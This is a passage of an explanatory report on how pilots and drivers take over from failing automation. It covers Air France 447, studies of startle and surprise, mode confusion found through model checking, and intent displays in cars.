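These delays are conventions for testing a design, and they don't show how fast airline pilots respond. A test pilot knows that a failure is coming, but an airline crew may not, and surprise can slow their response considerably. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) made pilot response time one of twelve topics for recommendations after the 737 MAX accidents.

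The 3 seconds also start only when the crew recognizes the problem, which can be very late. The FAA warns that if the autopilot slowly rolls the aircraft off course in cruise, the crew may not notice for "a significant period of time" unless an alert sounds. It also says manufacturers should not assume that movement of the control wheel alone is enough for the crew to recognize a problem. China Airlines 006 supports this advice, because its captain missed the wheel turning all the way to the autopilot's limit. The FAA advises manufacturers to consider an alert for uneven engine thrust, which was the original problem on that flight.

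## First actions after takeover, and training for them

A pilot who takes over after noticing a problem may not know what caused it. Instructors teach pilots to make the aircraft safe before looking for the cause, because diagnosis can take minutes and an aircraft or car that nobody is controlling properly can become dangerous in seconds.

This order works best when some action is safe whatever the cause. In an aircraft, that action is often to set a known combination of pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon) and engine thrust. At a given weight and altitude, each combination produces a predictable speed, so pilots can still fly at a safe speed when their speed indicators have failed. The nearest equivalent in a car is to stay in the lane at a steady speed, with a safe gap to the vehicle in front.

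In both cases the person keeps the result steady, which may require moving the controls. A driver who takes over in a bend has to keep the wheel turned to stay in the lane.

### Air France 447: the first minute

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The aircraft had been flying level at 35,000 feet with its nose about 2.5 degrees up.

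| Seconds after disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The aircraft rolls 8 degrees to the right in two seconds. The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 4 | A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 | The other pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". The pilot flying moves the stick from side to side, almost to its limits, and raises the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. |
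| 20–30 | The other pilot notices the climb and repeatedly asks him to descend. He lowers the nose, but the aircraft keeps climbing. |
| 31 | The left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 less than before. |
| 44 | The roll is under control and the nose is about 6 degrees up. |
| 46 | The stall warning starts again and keeps sounding. The pilot flying applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
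| Just over 60 | The aircraft reaches about 38,000 feet with its nose 16 degrees up. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The aircraft stalled and fell for more than three minutes, and the crew never identified the stall.

Going by the BEA's figures, the pilot could probably have stabilised the aircraft by keeping the nose near 2.5 degrees, levelling the wings with small movements, and increasing the thrust. The flight controls had switched to a backup mode that still held the aircraft almost level if the pilot left the pitch alone, so only the roll needed regular correction. But doing nothing would not have been safe for long, because the engine fans were turning at 84% of their reference speed and level flight needed about 95%. In the backup mode, an aircraft with too little thrust would eventually stall even if nobody touched the stick.

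Pulling the nose up quickly slowed the aircraft. An aircraft flying at 240 metres a second that climbs 2,000 feet (610 metres) on momentum alone slows to √(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 610), or about 214 metres a second. That is an 11% loss, at an altitude where the margin above the stall was already small.

The pilot flying had some reasons to pull up at first. The blocked probes made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so he may have been trying to regain height, and he had wanted to climb above the clouds for some time. The BEA attributed the size of his first inputs to startle and a lack of practice flying by hand at high altitude, but found it harder to explain why he kept pulling up.

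The pilot not flying began reading out the failure messages 13 seconds after the disconnection, before the aircraft was stable, so for a while nobody was checking the climb. He then asked the pilot flying to descend but did not give him a pitch to aim for, such as two and a half degrees, which he could have checked on his display.

The crew did not use Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which included switching off the flight director. They left it on, and at times it reappeared with guidance to climb. Their training for unreliable airspeed had been quite different, without the many failure messages they saw in this flight. The BEA also found that other crews who lost their speed indications in cruise had never applied the emergency manoeuvre either, so it is hard to attribute the omission to the weaknesses of these two pilots.

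### Startle and surprise

*Startle* is an involuntary bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as the bang of a lightning strike. The eyes close, the muscles tense, the heart speeds up and the person briefly stops what they were doing. *Surprise* is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive. It usually lasts longer than startle because it ends only when the person has made sense of the situation, which may require interpreting it differently. A person can be surprised by a slow, silent change, or startled by a loud noise they expected.

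A startled pilot mainly needs to calm down, while a surprised one needs a better explanation of the situation. Startle and surprise often occur together, and stress makes it harder to find that explanation. The Air France pilots had both problems. An alarm sounded in a quiet cockpit at night, and nothing on their displays directly showed that the speed measurements had failed.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

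*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) compared each pilot's responses to an expected and an unexpected stall. Twenty airline pilots first had a 20-minute briefing that covered the FAA's recommended steps for recovering from a stall. They then practised recovering from eight upsets in a moving simulator, repeating the last one until they got it right.

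Each pilot then experienced the same stall twice. A strong tailwind reduced the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the trim moved towards nose-up. In the expected version, the experimenters told the pilots the stall would come as they crossed a landmark. In the unexpected version, the pilots believed they had moved on to a study of sensory illusions. Just before the stall, the experimenters asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale displayed beside the throttles, which took their eyes off the instruments. Half the pilots had the unexpected version first.

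| What the pilot should do | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who did it when surprised (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle before using the other controls | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by pitching the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push enough, and for long enough, to prevent late or repeated stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help | 9 | 3 |

When the pilots were surprised, their mean response time rose from 2.02 to 4.12 seconds. Fourteen met fewer of the four criteria, and none met more. But all of the pilots recovered in both versions, and mean height loss increased only from 1,508 to 1,693 feet.

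The experiment cannot show how much of the delay came from surprise. The pilots were looking away when the unexpected stall began, so part of the extra two seconds was probably the time they took to look back at the instruments. Landman and colleagues warned that the distraction had probably affected the timings.

Looking away explains mistakes in the order of actions less well, because a pilot who looks back late can still push the nose down first. But to meet the criterion for order, a pilot also had to avoid strong roll or rudder inputs within two seconds of starting to push. Some pilots who failed it did push the nose down, but tried to correct the roll at the same time. The pilot flying Air France 447 also became absorbed in the roll, which is the most visible problem but not the most urgent one.

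The short training is another limit. Even when they expected the stall, half the pilots failed the third criterion, so the researchers could not rule out that fully trained pilots would cope better with surprise. The experiment was also a weak test of startle. On a 0-to-10 scale, the pilots' average surprise rating rose from 1.4 to 8.4, but their average startle rating rose only from 1.2 to 4.3.

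### Procedures for managing startle

Some airlines teach a short routine for the moments after a shock. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) paid for a trial of one such routine, described in NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018). NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, developed the routine with the airline KLM. They borrowed its name, "Unload, Roll, Power", from the steps that KLM pilots already used to recover an aircraft from an upset, and applied it to a "mental upset":

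1. *Unload.* Push your back into the seat, to avoid fixating on one instrument. Breathe in deeply through the nose and out slowly through the mouth. Tense and relax your muscles, then ask the other pilot an open question, using their name.
2. *Roll.* Say what you see, hear, feel and smell before interpreting it. The other pilot corrects or adds to this, and only then do you discuss what it means.
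3. *Power.* Ask whether information is missing, whether the sources conflict and whether your assumptions are correct. Then plan ahead.

The routine deliberately delays intervention, so pilots should not start it during an upset, a terrain or traffic warning, or an explosive decompression. They deal with the immediate danger first and can use the routine afterwards.

The report's summary gives the number of pilots as 40, but the detailed results cover 44. Nineteen of them had usable scores both before any training and after all of it. The number who called out observations before interpreting them rose from 8 to 16, the number who checked on their colleague rose from 4 to 13, and the number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15.

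These results show that pilots can learn the routine in about three hours, but are weak evidence that it makes flying safer. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and the pilots faced a different failure in each test. Some of the new habits also faded within the session. Of the 37 pilots whose posture was visible on video, 18 moved back in their seats after the classroom lesson, but only 13 did so at the end.

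Two months later, 18 pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half of them had been startled or surprised since the training, but only one had used the routine to control their emotions when it happened.

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, ran a better test, with a control group. They taught twelve airline pilots a routine called COOL:

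- *Calm down:* take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice how hard you are pushing or pulling the controls.
- *Observe:* call out pitch, speed, bank, altitude and vertical speed, along with anything unusual.
- *Outline:* say what makes sense and what doesn't, and name the problem. If the cause is unclear, describe the aircraft's behaviour instead.
- *Lead:* state a plan and carry it out.

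Twelve other pilots practised with the same failures but did not learn the routine. All 24 then flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft alone through four new problems: a wing flap that stuck, cargo that slid towards the tail, a false stall warning after a bird strike, and an airspeed indicator that gradually went wrong. The researchers scored each pilot on a set of appropriate responses.

| Type of response | COOL group, mean score | Control group, mean score |
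|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The trained pilots made better decisions later but flew the aircraft worse in the first moments. When the flap stuck, all twelve control pilots kept the bank below 40 degrees, compared with eight of the twelve trained pilots. When the cargo slid back and the nose pitched up violently, ten trained pilots let it rise too far, and at least five of them started calling out readings before they had recovered. The instructions had stressed that flying the aircraft came first. Landman and colleagues suggested that the pilots may have been unusually keen to use what they had just learned, and that adding "Fly" as the first step might help.

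The most interesting result for takeovers from opaque machines is that the two groups scored equally on diagnosis. No pilot in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. But the trained pilots more often chose actions that would be sensible whatever the cause was. Five of the eleven who could be scored on height flew the circuit higher to leave more room for recovery, compared with one of eleven in the control group.

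In the airspeed problem, half the pilots in each group took more than two minutes to reduce the throttle, even though a checklist in the cockpit gave known safe pitch and power settings. Pilots first had to realise that the airspeed indicator was wrong, which was difficult because the error grew by only one knot a second.

### What pilots do in real flights

A large European airline introduced a similar routine, the "reset", in 2017. The pilot announces a reset, sits back, breathes, tenses and relaxes the muscles, and checks on the other pilot. The reset comes after two more urgent steps, in which pilots protect themselves, for example with an oxygen mask, and bring the flight path under control.

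*Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 239 of the airline's roughly 3,500 pilots. Of the 217 who had experienced a startle or surprise in real flight, 85 (39%) had used the reset. This understates how often pilots used it when they could have. Of the 132 who had not used it, 56 said they were unfamiliar with it, in some cases because the event happened before the airline introduced it. Excluding those 56, the share is 53%.

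Another 22 pilots said they had needed to act urgently. Vlaskamp and colleagues use the term "startle paradox" for the problem that the routine is hardest to use when it would help most. Even pilots who used the reset often left parts out. About 70% of them checked on their colleague and 68% took deep breaths, but only 22% announced the reset, so a shorter routine would probably lose little of the benefit.

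Of the 85 users, 71 rated the reset moderately or very useful. Those ratings come from volunteers recalling events that may have happened years earlier, and about 35% of the respondents were instructors, compared with 20% of the airline's pilots. Two of the researchers worked for the airline. The survey is good evidence that pilots can use the routine in real flights, but it cannot show that it improved their flying.

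Together, the studies support a brief pause only once the aircraft is under control, and the 2020 experiment gives some reason to think that pausing earlier does harm. The survey mentions a shorter routine with the steps in a better order: Aviate, Breathe, Check. In a comparison by Piras and colleagues (2023), pilots rated it more useful than COOL.

### Unpredictable practice and manual skill

In a typical simulator session, pilots know roughly which failure is coming. The BEA criticised this after the Air France crash, because pilots who practise known scenarios learn the manoeuvre but not how to recognise, under stress, that they need it. Casner and colleagues (2013), whose results Landman and colleagues cite, found that surprised pilots responded more slowly and had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned.

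One remedy is to vary the failures and stop announcing them. NLR recommends that instructors simulate both explosive and subtle losses of cabin pressure, so that pilots do not learn to recognise only one version. It also advises airlines not to publish full lesson plans for some courses. In 2018, Landman and colleagues tested this kind of training in a simulator. Pilots who had practised with varied, unpredictable problems coped better with a surprising new one than pilots whose practice had been predictable. The study was small, and no simulator can fully reproduce the shock of a real failure, because pilots go into it expecting trouble.

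Pilots also need to be able to carry out the first action by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what came next and recognising instrument failures.

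This only partly supports Bainbridge's prediction that control skills fade, and fits her concern about diagnosis better. It also suggests that hand-flying on a clear day with every display working is not enough to maintain the skills pilots need in a difficult takeover.

The two co-pilots of Air France 447 had not trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude, where airline pilots almost never do so and the plane needs much gentler handling. The pilot at the controls may never have had the skill he needed, in which case refresher training in ordinary manual flying would not have helped him much.

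### When there is no safe state to hold

Holding a steady state is useful only if that state will stay safe for longer than the diagnosis takes. A car that stays in its lane at a steady 70 mph will hit a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead in about three seconds, so the driver has to brake or steer before working out why the car did not slow down.

A driver who takes over halfway through a lane change cannot simply hold the car's position, because that would leave it straddling two lanes. The driver has to choose one, and the right choice depends on the traffic and perhaps on why the car was changing lanes. Stopping in a live motorway lane is also risky.

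A safe action can also stop working. For most of the first 46 seconds, the Air France crew could have levelled the aircraft and set a suitable thrust. According to the BEA, nine seconds after the continuous stall warning began, the crew could have brought the aircraft back within its limits only by pushing the nose down and descending, not by returning to the normal cruising pitch.

On the 737 MAX, pilots could not set a pitch and leave the aircraft alone, because they had to keep correcting the trim until they stopped MCAS.

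In cases like these, the first action has to match the danger, such as lowering the nose in a stall, braking when a gap is closing, or trimming when the nose keeps dropping. Pilots and drivers can practise these responses until they need little thought, and none of them requires knowing why the automation failed. But the person has to recognise the danger first. The Air France crew heard a stall warning for 54 seconds without acting on it.

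## Working out what the machine was doing

Once the aircraft is level or the car is steady in its lane, the person has time to work out what the machine was doing. They should do this before switching it back on, because whatever caused the surprise may still be there. At Nagoya, go-around mode was still active when the crew engaged the autopilots. The person may also find an unfinished task, such as a turn that air traffic control still expects.

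### Five questions, in order

A Boeing 737-700 captain's report from December 2007, quoted by Rosenkrans (2008) in *Autoflight Audit*, shows what pilots have to work out when they diagnose the automation's behavior. The aircraft was turning to an assigned heading of 325 degrees when it hit another aircraft's wake. The turbulence changed the mode, and neither pilot noticed. The aircraft flew past the heading and went about 70 degrees off course.

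| Question | Where to look | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| What mode is it in? | The mode display | Control wheel steering, in which the autopilot holds what the pilot last set with the wheel |
| What target is it using? | The selected values that apply in that mode | Not the 325 degrees on the control panel |
| What changed last? | Recent inputs and the other pilot's memory | The mode, which had been heading select |
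| What triggered the change? | Inputs, warnings and conditions outside | Wake turbulence |
| What would have happened next? | The rules of the mode | The aircraft would have kept turning |

The mode comes first because it determines which targets apply. A pilot who started with the control panel would have seen the correct heading there and might have concluded that all was well.

Some of this evidence disappears when the person disconnects the machine, because the display then shows the new state. If there is time, it helps to glance at the mode before disconnecting. A flight recorder or a car's log may hold the exact sequence of events, but the person at the controls usually can't read it, so logs mostly help mechanics and investigators afterwards.

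When looking for the last change, pilots should start with their own inputs. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed 234 reports of automation surprises filed by US airline crews in 2012. They identified the trigger in 213 of the reports, and in 140 it was something the pilots had done. In 73 of those 140, the pilots had been trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control.

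The kind of surprise is also a clue to its cause. Pilots' actions had led to all 11 cases of disappearing flight-plan data that Trippe and Mauro could trace, although pilots complain that flight management computers "drop" waypoints on their own. By contrast, pilots had set off only two of ten unexpected autopilot disconnections. These numbers are small, and the analysts often had to infer the cause from the pilot's own account.

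Sometimes nobody would guess what triggered a mode change. Rosenkrans describes a DC-9 first officer who accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb while cleaning its panel with a wet wipe. The crew noticed when an alert sounded after the aircraft had climbed 250 feet.

### When to stop diagnosing

The person should stop trying to work out what the machine was doing as soon as the aircraft or car needs their attention again. They can also stop when every remaining explanation calls for the same action. The 737 crew did not need to know about the turbulence to select the heading mode again and watch whether the aircraft rolled out at 325 degrees. If the machine then did something else unexplained, it would be sensible to leave it off, provided the crew were comfortable flying by hand.

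A driver alone in a car should do very little diagnosis while the car is moving. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 90 metres while the driver spends three seconds reading a screen.

Pilots often recover without switching fully to manual control. Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise in 200 reports. The crew resorted to manual control in 90 and kept using some automation in the other 110. Crews who had been using vertical navigation kept it on in 32% of cases, while those using horizontal navigation kept it on in 56%. The reports don't establish which crews chose well, or whether those who left the automation on had understood it. But crews may be more willing to keep a mode they can explain, and vertical navigation is particularly hard to explain.

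### How well pilots explain a surprise

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of unexpected behaviour and asked them for as many explanations as they could think of. Of the questionnaires, 178 were usable. Every pilot received the takeoff case, and half received each of the other cases. The researchers accepted an explanation if it gave an accurate cause, even if the pilot did not describe how that cause produced the behaviour.

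| What the aircraft did | Why | All of the pilot's explanations acceptable | At least one acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew through the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline | It met the beam too fast or at too sharp an angle for the autopilot's bank limit | 83% | 91% |
| Ignored a new, lower altitude and kept climbing | The autopilot had already begun capturing the old altitude and did not respond to the new one | 49% | 58% |
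| Did not turn just after takeoff | The autopilot keeps the takeoff track until a set altitude | 48% | 68% |
| Did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route, so the aircraft stayed on its last heading | 29% | 42% |
| Missed altitude restrictions during descent | The aircraft's position, height and speed made the programmed descent unachievable | 21% | 39% |

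(The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, but in the results 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots.)

Pilots did best on the radio beam case, a problem they would also face when flying by hand. The takeoff and altitude cases depend on autopilot rules that have no equivalent in manual flight. The two hardest cases depend on how the flight management computer stores and uses data, most of which the pilot can't see.

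Neither flight hours nor years of flying predicted the quality of the pilots' explanations, even though the captains averaged about 10,900 hours and the first officers about 2,400. One possible reason is that pilots often never learn what caused a surprise, so a wrong explanation could last a whole career. In the reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, many pilots who suspected a malfunction had contacted maintenance, but they rarely mentioned what maintenance found.

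The differences between the cases are more informative than the individual percentages, which do not estimate how often a crew would get the diagnosis right in flight. The pilots did not have to fly while they answered, but they also had no instruments to consult, and some of the cases may not have applied to the aircraft they flew.

### Wrong models and missing information

A *mental model* is a person's idea of how a machine works, which they use to predict what it will do. In *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, Mauro distinguishes surprises that come from an inadequate mental model from those that come from inadequate information about the machine's current state.

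Boeing research described by Rosenkrans found that some pilots wrongly assumed every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the stored flight plan. A pilot who believes this can read every display correctly and still predict the wrong level-off. Pilots also missed 30–40% of mode changes, although a green box briefly highlighted each one on the display. After missing a change, even a pilot who knows the rules perfectly may apply them to the wrong mode.

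One way to tell whether a pilot misunderstood the automation or lacked information about its state is to show the pilot the current mode and targets and ask what the aircraft will do next. A wrong answer suggests that the pilot misunderstands how the automation works. If the answer is right, the pilot probably lacked the information at the time.

Training can correct a wrong model, such as the pilot's mistaken rule about altitude targets, which a brighter green box would not fix. Mauro and colleagues want pilots to learn what each mode controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches a target or fails to. Pilots who lack information, like the one who missed the change, need a better display or better habits of looking, not a lecture on the rules.

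Designers can also change the machine so that a simple mental model of it is accurate. A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control. Boeing researchers proposed a design with seven modes and labels that describe the flight path, such as "CLIMB".

### Running the machine and the model side by side

Engineers can look for wrong mental models before anyone flies the aircraft. They describe the machine as a *state machine*, a list of possible states with rules for how each event changes the state. They write a second state machine for the user's mental model, run both on the same events and look for a point where the predictions differ. In this formal account, mode confusion can cause a surprise at that point.

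*Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) demonstrated the method on an incident that Everett Palmer reported from a NASA study. Twenty-two airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators, and one crew climbed through its assigned altitude.

On the MD-88, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a fixed vertical speed or a fixed airspeed. A separate function, *altitude capture*, makes the aircraft stop at the selected altitude when armed. As the aircraft gets close, the autopilot enters a levelling-off mode, which disarms capture. If the pilot doesn't intervene, this mode levels the aircraft at the selected altitude. But if the pilot then selects another climb mode, capture is still disarmed, so the autopilot won't stop the climb.

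The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The "believed mode" below follows the simple model that Rushby considered plausible for a pilot, in which capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude.

| Event | True mode | Believed mode | Same prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain sets 5,000 feet and a climb of 2,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed, capture armed | Vertical speed, capture armed | Yes |
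| Passing 4,000 feet, he presses the airspeed button | Airspeed, capture armed | Airspeed, capture armed | Yes |
| Three seconds later, the autopilot changes mode | Levelling off, capture disarmed | Airspeed, capture armed | Yes, level at 5,000 feet |
| A tenth of a second later, he sets about 4,000 feet a minute | Vertical speed, capture disarmed | Vertical speed, capture armed | No, the aircraft will not level off |
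| The aircraft reaches 5,000 feet | Vertical speed, capture disarmed | Altitude hold | No |

The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the altitude hold button. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. His diagnosis was wrong, because capture had armed and the autopilot had later disarmed it. His action was right under either explanation, so he didn't need to diagnose the problem further before pressing the button. But if he kept the wrong explanation, he might check the arming more carefully on the next flight and still make the same mistake.

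Nobody can read and react to a mode change in a tenth of a second. According to the slide *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot looked at the mode display before reaching for the vertical speed wheel, and the mode changed while he was reaching.

Rushby described the real system with two variables, the pitch mode and whether capture was armed. The pilot's model needed one more, which was whether the pilot believed capture was on. The two descriptions agree as long as

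believed capture = (capture armed) OR (pitch mode = levelling off).

A program called Murφ tried the possible events in different orders, checking this condition after each event. In 0.24 seconds it found the sequence that had surprised the captain: arm capture, approach the altitude, select vertical speed.

Leveson and Palmer had already found the problem by examining a formal description by hand, and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby added their repair to his version, the program found a new surprise, in which selecting altitude hold during the climb disarmed capture. After two further changes, it found no mismatch in any reachable state. Checking every combination was easy because there were only seven. Rushby did not know how closely his description matched the real autopilot, so the exercise demonstrates the method but doesn't certify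 a repair for the MD-88.

Degani and the computer scientist Michael Heymann worked on a related condition for displays. They grouped a machine's states by what matters for the user's task. On the MD-88, one group contains the states in which the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude, and the other contains those in which it will climb past it. An interface is adequate for the task if the user can always tell, from the display and what they know about the machine, which group the machine is in now and which it will enter after the next event. The user does not need to distinguish between states within a group.

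Degani's car fails this test because it had no indicator to show that cruise control was engaged. On the MD-88, one display window went blank when capture disarmed and another showed the new pitch mode. A pilot who knew the rules and had time to read the display could have predicted the result. The MD-88 therefore needed either different logic or better-trained pilots, and different logic seems much better because the captain had only a tenth of a second.

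### Where the method runs out

No one can read a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby's method tests a plausible one, perhaps taken from training material. The method can show that a surprise is possible, but not how often it will happen. It also leaves out most of what affects attention. When Rushby added an indicator light to the model, his simulated pilot read the light and acted in a single step, so the mode could not change in between.

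*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes formal verification as proving properties of an "appropriately scaled model" of a system. A proof therefore applies to the real system only as far as the model matches it. Simplified models can still be useful. Rosenkrans reports that a team from NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins found hidden modes, ignored pilot inputs and missing feedback in a partial analysis of a simplified regional-jet system.

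A more serious limit is that the method needs an explicit list of modes and the rules for moving between them, which a learned driving model doesn't have. An engineer could label its behaviour "keeping lane", "slowing" and "changing lanes", but could not write down which camera images make it switch from one to another. A large language model likewise produces its next step from the text it has received, without a fixed set of modes.

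Engineers can still apply the method to the conventional software around a learned model. For example, they could use it to determine whether pressing the accelerator leaves cruise control engaged, but not whether the car will brake at the next shadow. The five questions have the same limitation, because during phantom braking a driver can usually answer the first three but often not the last two.

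### Explanations after the takeover

A car can explain why it requested a takeover once the driver has time to listen. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, tested this in a simulator with 45 drivers aged 22 to 28. The Level 3 car could not handle curves tighter than a 230-metre radius or fog with visibility under 40 metres, and all the drivers read about these limits beforehand.

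One group heard only "Take over!" A second group also heard the trigger, such as "Thick fog". The third group heard the trigger too, and five seconds after switching the automation back on, they heard a ten-second explanation that included the limit the car had reached. Each driver went through 13 situations, several of which combined a curve with fog so that the trigger was ambiguous.

In the final test, the car approached a sharp curve without issuing a takeover request. The automation switched itself off at its limit, and a driver who did nothing would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later.

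| Group of 15 drivers | Median score on the car's limits (of 13) | Took over before the automation switched off | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Request and trigger | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Request, trigger and later explanation | 13 | 12 | 1 |

This is encouraging because the explanation seems to have helped drivers when the system failed silently and they had to start the takeover themselves. It also did not measurably increase their workload. But the groups were small. If the explanation had no effect, a difference as large as six crashes against one would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The difference in takeover timing between those two groups was not statistically significant either.

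The final test also closely resembled the practice. Drivers had already met four sharp curves that exceeded the limit, one of them with the same radius and clear visibility. They had no other task to distract them, and a road sign showed how sharp the curve was. The experiment shows that drivers can remember a limit they have just heard explained several times. It is still unclear whether they would recognise a limit they had not met before, or remember this one months later.

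Drivers can also feel that they understand a system better when they don't. Matsuo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Körber and colleagues gave drivers explanations 14 seconds after the takeover request. The drivers felt they understood the system better, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

The dataset *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) comes from a simulator study of 64 drivers that compared a basic interface with one that gave explanations before, during and after the task. The explanations did not significantly shorten takeover time, but variation in the steering angle fell by 58%. Because the explanations came at all three stages, the result can't show how much the later ones contributed.

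Matsuo and colleagues could give drivers an accurate reason because they had programmed the simulated car with two exact limits. A learned driving system may have no such limits to report, so its manufacturer would have to produce the explanation in some other way. A plausible but wrong explanation could leave drivers with a worse mental model than no explanation at all.

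## Showing the machine's next action in advance

To help with the current takeover, the machine has to show what it is about to do while the person can still stop it, because an explanation given afterward can help only with later takeovers. An *intent display* is any cue that gives this advance notice, such as words, a picture or a force that the person feels through the controls.

### Four ways to show intent

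A car about to move left around a parked van could display the mode "lane change", draw its path on the windscreen, show the words "Passing parked van", or start turning the steering wheel under the driver's hands.

| Form | What it conveys well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mode text | Which rules apply now, and sometimes which mode comes next | What those rules will do here, unless the person knows them |
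| Drawn path | Where the machine plans to go | The reason, and anything beyond the end of the line |
| Statement of goal and reason | What the machine is trying to do and why | The exact movement, and it takes time to read |
| Force through the controls | The direction and strength of what the machine is doing now | The reason and the later steps, or everything if the person's hands are elsewhere |

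Cockpit mode displays already show some of what the automation will do next, because they include armed modes, such as altitude capture on the MD-88. An armed mode takes over when a certain condition is met.

A drawn path requires much less knowledge than mode text, but it has a limited length. Suppose a car has not detected a stopped vehicle, and its path runs straight through it. If the line covers the next *T* seconds, the driver has *T* seconds until impact when the end of the line reaches the vehicle. Braking from speed *v* at deceleration *a* takes up *v*/2*a* of that, which leaves *T* − *v*/2*a* for noticing the problem and responding. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, the driver has:

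| Speed | 3-second line | 5-second line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |
| 120 km/h | 0.2 s | 2.2 s |

An attentive driver may see the stopped vehicle much earlier, but can't tell from the line whether the car will stop for it until the line reaches that vehicle. A display that works well in a city may therefore be nearly useless on a motorway.

Force works differently. In *haptic shared control*, the person and the machine both apply force to the same control, so each movement is a kind of negotiation. In a simple version, the steering wheel behaves as if a spring connected it to the angle that the machine has calculated:

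torque = *K* × (machine's angle − actual angle)

If *K* is 0.2 newton-metres per degree and the machine's angle is 10 degrees to the left, a driver who holds the wheel straight feels a pull of 2 newton-metres, which at the rim is roughly the weight of a litre of water. The driver can feel the difference without looking at anything, and can either keep holding the wheel or let it turn. If *K* is too low, the pull is easy to miss, and if it is too high, overriding the machine takes too much effort.

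In experiments by Wolfgang Spiessl, feedback through the steering wheel helped drivers recognise the automation's errors. A slow drift out of the lane was still hard to recognise, so Spiessl built a display of the car's predicted path, which drivers could compare with the road.

Moving thrust levers are a similar cue in aircraft. On many airliners, motors move the levers when the autothrottle changes the engine power, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel the power going to idle before the speed falls. On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, the levers stay still. A moving control helps only a pilot who is touching or watching it, and the captain of China Airlines 006 was doing neither. Pilots also can't tell from the force on a control what is causing it, which was part of the problem at Nagoya.

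### The agent transparency model

Designers also have to choose what to show. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a three-level model for making that choice in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. An *agent* here is any machine that pursues goals with some independence, such as a robot or a planning program. The example below applies the three levels to a braking car.

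| Level | What the machine shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | "Slowing from 70 to 50 mph" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Possible vehicle ahead" |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success and any uncertainty | "Truck behind will be 15 metres away. Detection uncertain" |

The levels correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but they do not build on each other in the same way, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. That seems right for phantom braking, which is often over before a driver could read a reason.

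*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) summarises three US military research programmes that tested what the levels add. In one, people looked for threats in a simulated environment while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for their squad. They predicted the robot's future state better when its display covered all three levels than when it left out the predictions. Showing the robot's uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. Workload did not differ between the displays.

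In another research programme, software recommended plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. People were best at accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones when they saw all three levels. Seeing all three did not slow them down in the first experiment, but in a replication they responded more slowly when there was more to read on the display.

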